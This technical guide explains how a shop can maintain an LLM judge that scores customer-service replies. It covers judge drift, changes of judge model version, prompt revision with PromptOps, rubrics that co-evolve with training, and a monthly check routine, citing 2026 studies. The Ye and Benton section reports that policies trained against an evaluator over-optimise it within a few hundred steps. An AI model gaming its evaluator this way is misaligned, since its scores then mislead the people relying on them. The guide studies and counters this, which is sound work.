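To find the cause, the team needs a fixed set of old cases, stored with the staff's labels and the judge's original verdicts. The team runs the current judge on these cases and asks staff to regrade some of them without seeing the earlier labels.

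| Cause | Judge's verdicts on old cases | Staff's labels on old cases | Agreement on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cases | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls, mainly because of new or newly common kinds of message |
| Changed human standard | Unchanged | Change, mostly in one direction | Falls where the new standard applies |
| Changed judge model | Change | Unchanged | Can fall on any kind of message |

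The term judge drift covers different cases and changed standards, because Kleinkop and colleagues define it for a judge that itself stays the same.

People don't always make the same choice twice, even when nothing has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to weigh fewer factors as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow real changes of view and ignore the effects of tiredness, but that choices alone rarely show which of the two caused a changed answer.

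The shop can use the rate at which staff reverse their choices on repeated comparisons as a baseline. Suppose they normally reverse 8 of 50. If they reverse 9 in April, that is probably noise. But if they reverse 18, and 12 of those now favour the reply that states the new, longer return period, the standard has changed.

Repeatedly checking the judge against the old labels creates false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of running a significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. This raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

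Li's alternative tests whether the judge has changed by keeping a running total. The total starts at 1, grows when the judge's scores are further from the human labels than usual, and shrinks when they aren't. If the judge is unchanged, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li keeps ten totals, one for scores that are too high and one for scores that are too low on each of five criteria. The chance that any of them raises a false alarm by reaching 100 is therefore at most 10%, however often the team checks.

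This test detected a real change of model in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 new items, when there were 200 old cases and one was rescored for every five new items. With 50 old cases and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four runs. The method also assumes that the old labels still hold, so it can't replace regrading by staff.

### When the judge model changes

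A newer judge model isn't necessarily stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals, and found a different kind of change in each model.

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could convert the old scores into the new ones.
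- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations wouldn't have noticed.

Switching between the two Mistral versions replaced 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%. Two runs of the same version would replace about 45%, so much of that turnover is noise.

Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 test judgements before putting a new judge into use. If the judge gives more than half the cases the same score, or barely separates sound cases from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use it. If the old and new judges' rankings differ by more than either judge's own rankings vary between runs, the team should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, adjusting them may be enough.

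Adjusting the scores can still leave a lot of disagreement. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, and the adjustment reduced this only to 19%. Zhang and Yang set their thresholds after seeing some of the data, and the Mistral judge that failed on proposals worked normally on code reviews, so the shop should run the test on its own replies.

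A provider can change the judge model without notice. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checks for this using an identifying fingerprint that the provider returns with each judgement, and warns that without a fingerprint, a fixed model name can't rule out such a change.

### PromptOps: revising the prompt repeatedly

The team can revise the judge prompt when the cases or the standard have changed. PromptOps, the system built by Kleinkop and colleagues, divides this work into four decisions.

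- **When to optimise.** The system can follow a schedule, or start when the judge's average error over recent cases reaches a threshold.
- **Which optimiser to use.** It can run one method or several in sequence.
- **Which records to use.** By default, the training records are those that arrived since the last revision, and the development set, on which the optimiser compares candidates, is the previous revision's training records.
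- **How to revise the prompt.** The chosen method can change the instructions, the rubric or the examples.

Kleinkop and colleagues compared GEPA, which revises several promising prompts in parallel, with three other approaches. SIMBA adds either a rule or new examples at each step. Rubric synthesis has a stronger model write 12 new rubrics, six of them from scratch, then keeps the best rubric among these and the current one. Example selection leaves the instructions unchanged and searches for the most useful set of human-scored examples.

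The data come from 600 German–English conversations in online retail, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each run gave the judge 500 conversation turns in order and revised it after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. In the drift experiments, the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214.

The table shows how much lower the judge's mean absolute error was with the revised prompts than with the original. Each figure is the median of three runs on one type of stream, and a negative figure means the revised prompts did worse.

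| Judge | Method | Just before the shift | Just after | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Rubric synthesis, medium | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | GEPA, then example selection | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | SIMBA, then rubric synthesis | 57.9% | 6.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Example selection | 10.5% | 5.1% | 10.9% |
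| Gemma 4 | Rubric synthesis, large | 59.2% | −11.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4 | SIMBA, medium | 58.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Example selection | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Across all types of stream, all 12 combinations of judge and method outperformed the original prompt by the end, but ten had a smaller advantage than before the shift. Rubric synthesis was cheap and did very well until the shift, then lost the most, perhaps because its rubrics had become too specific to the earlier cases. No method was best for both judges. The drift experiments did not test GEPA and SIMBA alone on the same judge, so they don't show which works better under drift.

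The choice of records probably slowed the recovery. The revision after item 265 was based on items 164 to 265, half of them from before the shift. Its development set, items 96 to 163, came entirely from before the shift, so it favoured prompts that suited the old cases. In another type of stream, medium rubric synthesis with GPT-5.4-nano had an error 78% higher than the original prompt's just after the shift, and 106% higher after the revision at item 265. The method recovered only after item 417, when half the development set came from after the shift.

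Revising in response to errors worked better than revising on the schedule in most of the settings tested. With the most sensitive rule, which started a revision when the average error over 20 cases reached 0.4, rubric synthesis had an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the schedule. GEPA's error was 0.49, compared with either 0.55 or 0.59 on the schedule (Kleinkop and colleagues report both figures). But if the average error is nearly 0.5, a threshold of 0.4 will start a revision almost every time the 20-case window fills. The gain may therefore come from revising more often, which costs more, rather than from better timing.

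In these experiments, the system received the average of three people's ratings immediately after every judgement. A shop that had such ratings for every reply wouldn't need a judge. A real shop's ratings will be fewer, later and less consistent, so it should expect a slower recovery.

### When training changes the responses

If the shop trains its reply system against the judge, the training changes the replies the judge has to score. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell for every judge they trained on mathematics problems, and retraining on the newer answers helped. Judges trained on newer answers still did fairly well on the older ones. These judges only had to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the results may differ for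 judgments of taste.

Evaluators need updating partly because better responses are harder to tell apart. Once all the shop's drafts state the returns policy correctly, a criterion about the policy gives them all the same score and provides no training signal. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses this with a rubric writer that produces a new rubric after receiving each set of responses. The rubric writer earns a reward of v(1 − v) for each criterion, where v is the share of responses that meet it. The reward is 0.25 if four of eight responses meet a criterion and 0 if all eight do.

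Reversing every verdict would not change that reward, so a criterion that favours the worse responses would earn as much as one that favours the better ones. DynamicRubric therefore also trains the writer to reproduce the order of responses in ranked lists.

After one round of training, the experiment compared two ways of updating the rubric writer. Training it on the current policy's responses improved it more than continuing with the original policy's responses, which could make it worse. The policy then improved on all four writing benchmarks with the updated writer, and improved less with the old one. The experiment covered only one further round, and language models judged the writing, so people might not see the same improvement.

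A fixed schedule can update the evaluator too early or too late. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, found that under a fixed schedule, the share of requests on which every response received the same score rose from 29% at step 800 to 44% at step 1,000. Their system compares the wording and meaning of responses with nearly equal scores, saves those that differ for training the rubric writer, and ignores the rest. Training starts once high, nearly equal scores have become common. The system beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks.

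However, the system treats the response that the old rubric scored higher as the better one, and breaks ties with a fixed rule. When the scores are nearly equal, that choice is close to arbitrary, so the new rubric may end up scoring the worse response higher. The shop should send these pairs to staff instead.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026), of Stanford and Anthropic, did use outside feedback. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments, each against an evaluator about as capable as the model being trained. The outside feedback came from a stronger Claude model, which stood in for the human expert. One version of their method uses this feedback to revise the evaluator's prompt.

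1. The expert grades a sample of the policy's current outputs and explains each grade in writing.
2. A language model writes several rubrics from this feedback, and the program keeps the three that best match the expert's grades on validation outputs.
3. The policy trains against these rubrics for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 new outputs. If the average grade has clearly fallen, training stops and the process returns to step 1. Otherwise, it continues from step 3.

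Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's grades. For stories, that improvement was 39 points out of 100. Training against the original evaluator achieved 8% of it, while the rubrics achieved up to 35%. The rubrics used about 3,000 expert grades, a fiftieth of the number used in direct training, but later revisions added little. For research plans, the rubrics also achieved about 35%, no better than the original evaluator's 39%.

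Fine-tuning the evaluator on the expert's written assessments, at fixed intervals rather than when over-optimisation occurred, worked much better. For stories, this method achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer grades, and all of the improvement with three times fewer. For research plans, it achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer grades. The written reasons mattered. When the evaluator learned only from numerical grades, policies trained against it began to over-optimise within 200 steps of each update.

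Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Grading and explaining even 3,000 replies would take the shop's staff about 300 hours, at six minutes each. Choosing the best of 16 drafts without changing the reply system's weights would be much easier to maintain.

### A maintenance routine

For a judge in daily use, the shop's team could work as follows.

1. **Collect fresh labels.** Each month, staff compare 200 randomly chosen pairs of drafts, which takes about three and a half hours. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that immediate feedback may give too much weight to surface qualities, so staff should also grade some replies after seeing how the customer's problem turned out.
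2. **Set a trigger.** If agreement is normally 74%, the team could investigate when a month's figure falls below 66%. Chance alone would cause this in about one month in 200. With an ordinary 5% test, the team would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The stricter rule will miss small declines, so the team should also investigate after any known change to the policy, the products or the judge model.
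3. **Find the cause.** The team repeats the comparison on old cases and, if the judge model has changed, tests the new version before revising the prompt.
4. **Renew the training and validation sets.** Both need cases from after the change, split by order number as before. Staff relabel old pairs that the new policy affects. The team then scores the current prompt and two or three candidates on the same new validation pairs.
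5. **Check a fixed set of old cases.** The acceptance gate could also reject any candidate that makes more than three new mistakes on 100 old cases, which the optimiser should never see. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives an example of such a check, in which a fall in kappa from 0.61 to 0.58 passes and a fall to 0.53 brings a warning.
6. **Save every version.** *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists prompt and model versions among the basic records for any application built on a language model. The shop should also store the text of the returns policy in force at the time.
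7. **Rescore past results.** Scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. When a judge model became unavailable during the work on *OneDayAgent* (2026), its successor scored the same run at 77.27% instead of 80.39%. Rankings can change too. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 came first of seven models when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first with either of two judges from other companies.

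Suppose the old judge gave March's replies an average of 7.4, and the new judge gives March's replies 6.8 and June's replies 7.1. The reply system has probably improved, even though June's average is lower than the one the old judge gave March. When rescoring the March replies, the team should use the returns policy that applied in March, or the new judge will mark down replies that were correct when the shop sent them.
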